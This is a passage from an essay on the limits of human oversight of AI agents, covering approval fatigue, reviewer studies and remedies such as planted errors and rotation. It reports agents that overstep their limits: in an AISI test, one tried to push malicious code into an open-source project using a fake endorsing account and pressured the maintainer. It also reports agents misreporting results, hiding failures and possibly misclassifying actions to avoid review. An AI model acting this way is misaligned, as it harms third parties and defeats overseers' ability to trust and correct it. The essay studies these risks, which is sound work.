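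In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi describe what supervising an agent would take. The operator has to keep track of the agent's goal, its current plan and everything it has done so far, including which tools it chose, what information it gave them and what came back. The record of this may mislead her, because agents sometimes invent tools that don't exist, use real tools with the wrong settings or misreport the results. When several agents work together, one may fail to pass on something another needs. The operator is often also the person who wants the task done, so she is checking the work while trying to finish it.

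One safeguard is for the agent to stop and ask for permission. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the requests add up:

- An officer supervises 50 agents, and each takes 20 actions an hour, which makes 1,000 actions.
- The bank's software sends her one action in ten, or 100 an hour.
- She spends 30 seconds on each, which takes 50 minutes of every hour.

The reviewer has ten minutes of each hour left for everything else, and 900 actions an hour go ahead without her. If the bank doubles the number of agents, she will have to decide on each action she reviews in 15 seconds to keep up. Suppose 10 of the original 1,000 actions an hour are harmful and the software picks out 8 of them for review. If she catches half of those, she stops 4 harmful actions an hour and the other 6 take effect.

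Someone who approves an agent's actions for hours is likely to develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite programmers who describe supervising coding agents as stultifying. They also cite a 2026 Anthropic post on an "auto mode" for its coding agent, Claude Code, which the company describes in the title as "a safer way to skip permissions". Asking for approval less often reduces the fatigue, but more actions then go ahead without anyone looking at them.

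Developers can record how often users approve requests, but a high approval rate doesn't show whether anyone checked them, as with the Spanish police who followed VioGén. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest also measuring how long each review takes. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if people spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, their attention may be fading. People also get faster with practice, so developers would still need to compare review times with errors the reviewers are known to have missed.

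### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that long use of AI wears down the judgement, attention and knowledge of the job that an operator needs. As with Bainbridge's irony, a more capable system leaves the operator less prepared for its rare failures.

AI agents add a mechanism that Bainbridge didn't have to consider, because the machines she wrote about did not learn from their operators. Developers often train AI models on people's responses and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. A tired officer approves a short, confident summary faster than a long one full of doubts. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour short, confident summaries, even if nobody intends it, and the next tired officer will find it easier to approve without checking.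 An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which agents hid failures by making up files or results.

The evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. The paper relies on users' own reports, research on older kinds of automation, and early findings such as a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Much of this evidence is about people who use AI to do a job, and someone who checks a machine's work all day might lose different skills or lose them at a different rate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present the training loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

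Some people think the effects are modest and that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Norwegian trial gives some support to the view that users will adapt, but only for a tool that marks spots on a screen.

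Others expect that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Training AI systems on people's preferences may not help either if people prefer fluent, agreeable outputs.

They partly agree with people who say the answer is better tools, such as clearer records of what an agent did. But they argue that an operator needs attention to use a good record, and that a better display can't make up for the attention lost by spending the day approving requests.

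### Finding errors in an agent's record

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better record helps. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

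In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

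The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the written summary and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants said they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, much as a loan officer might accept a bad decision because the agent had requested all the right documents.

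For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record, so that clicking on a requirement took the participant to the relevant step. They compared this with the ordinary display:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when participants missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

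Participants worked faster with the new display but were not meaningfully more accurate. The averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small difference in accuracy came from two right answers that participants rejected when using the ordinary display. Those who missed an error were more confident with the new display, perhaps because it put green ticks beside requirements that the agent had assessed as met.

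With so few participants, the study can't rule out a real improvement in accuracy, and the confidence result is also uncertain. But the conditions were generous. Participants had about five minutes for each task and could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. The researchers had prepared the checklists by hand. Participants still missed almost half the errors, and an officer with 30 seconds and an automatically generated checklist would probably miss more.

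### The maintainer who refused the code

In a 2026 incident, a person stopped an agent under harder conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could solve a cyber security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against cyber misuse turned off, took the other two.

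In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, and a maintainer decides which to accept. According to AISI, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the agent created one account to submit the code and a second to pose as another person endorsing it. SecurityBrief UK reports that the agent also pressured the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

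Defenders of human control can fairly count this as a success, because the maintainer was in the loop and had the authority to refuse, and the agent's attempts to persuade the maintainer failed.

But the outcome depended heavily on one person's vigilance, and a single refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such code. If they rejected 95 per cent of malicious proposals, an agent that made 100 attempts would still get about five accepted. Adding reviewers may not make review safer either, because a second reviewer may be another account run by the agent, as the fake endorsement showed. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had contacted real people.

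AISI ran the tests under deliberately permissive conditions, so the figures don't measure how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. But they do show that an operator may have to deal with an agent that is trying to get its work approved, whereas the loan officer usually deals with mistakes that nobody has tried to hide.

### What the remedies cost

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers and employers to share the work of keeping operators competent. Developers would build in pauses at important decisions, group related actions so people can review them together, and leave routine checks to software. Employers would provide breaks and training, stop rewarding sheer output, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work. They recommend combining several measures, since breaks and planted errors still work when the operator's judgement is failing. But they have not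 tested the combination, and they acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

Practice without AI is the most direct response to deskilling, and the World Economic Forum essay compares it to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. Practising on live applications would mean more wrong decisions for applicants. In the earlier invented trial, officers were right on 80 per cent of files alone and 88 per cent with the system, so 100 people who applied on a practice day would get eight more. Officers can avoid this by practising on old files with known outcomes. Half a day of practice every two weeks would take 5 per cent of an officer's working time.

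Regular practice without AI may also not be enough to maintain skill. In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI after it was introduced. If AI caused the fall in detection, this practice did not prevent it.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, before their attention runs out. In the invented example, limiting each officer to 25 minutes of review per hour would require two trained officers for every 50 agents instead of one. At each change of shift, the new officer doesn't know what the agents have been doing, so she may miss a problem that built up over the previous hour.

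Planted errors can show when someone needs a break. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that an employer respond to missed errors with rest, rotation or retraining. But one person's results are only a rough guide. If the bank plants two errors an hour and an officer catches 8 of the 16 she sees in an eight-hour day, her true catch rate could plausibly be between 28 and 72 per cent. Planting ten an hour would give a better estimate, but would take five minutes of her reviewing time every hour. Planting errors is also a form of surveillance, and managers may be tempted to use the results to judge her performance. She might then concentrate on recognising the planted errors instead of the real ones.

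Reviewing only irreversible actions saves the most attention. Suppose one action in 50 is hard to undo, such as sending a refusal or paying out a loan. The officer would then get 20 requests an hour instead of 100 and could spend two and a half minutes on each in the same 50 minutes, which might be long enough to open the bank statement.

However, an irreversible action can depend on a mistake in a reversible one. Labelling the redundancy payment as salary is easy to undo, so the agent would do it without asking. By the time the officer sees the letter, the mistake is several steps back, and she will find it only if the request shows her how the agent calculated his income. The aquarium agent's guess at a child's ticket price was a similarly small step that made the final answer wrong. Somebody also has to decide which actions count as irreversible, and if the agent decides, it can bypass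 the officer by misclassifying one.

These measures all leave the officer checking work that the agent has planned. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, propose changing her job by splitting a large autonomous system into small components, each with an obvious purpose and a process that people can follow. The operator sets the strategy and priorities and decides when to use each component. To find suitable components, designers break a job down into its smallest tasks and rate each one for clarity of purpose, transparency and size. If a task scores badly, they consider the larger task it belongs to.

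Their example is a railway controller dealing with a disruption. "Select the best rerouting strategy" would be a bad component because it hides several actions and trade-offs. A good component would list the trains due to pass a blocked section in a given period, since the controller knows what the list is for and can check it. At the bank, one component might list every payment into an account, and another might average those the officer has marked as wages. She would have to decide about the €9,000 herself, which would also keep her in practice.

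She would handle fewer applications than an agent working alone, so the bank would lose some of the speed it wanted from AI. A component that predicts default could also be as hard to check as the risk score is now. Dettling and colleagues have not yet built or tested such a system, so nobody knows whether operators would keep their skills or how much slower the work would be.
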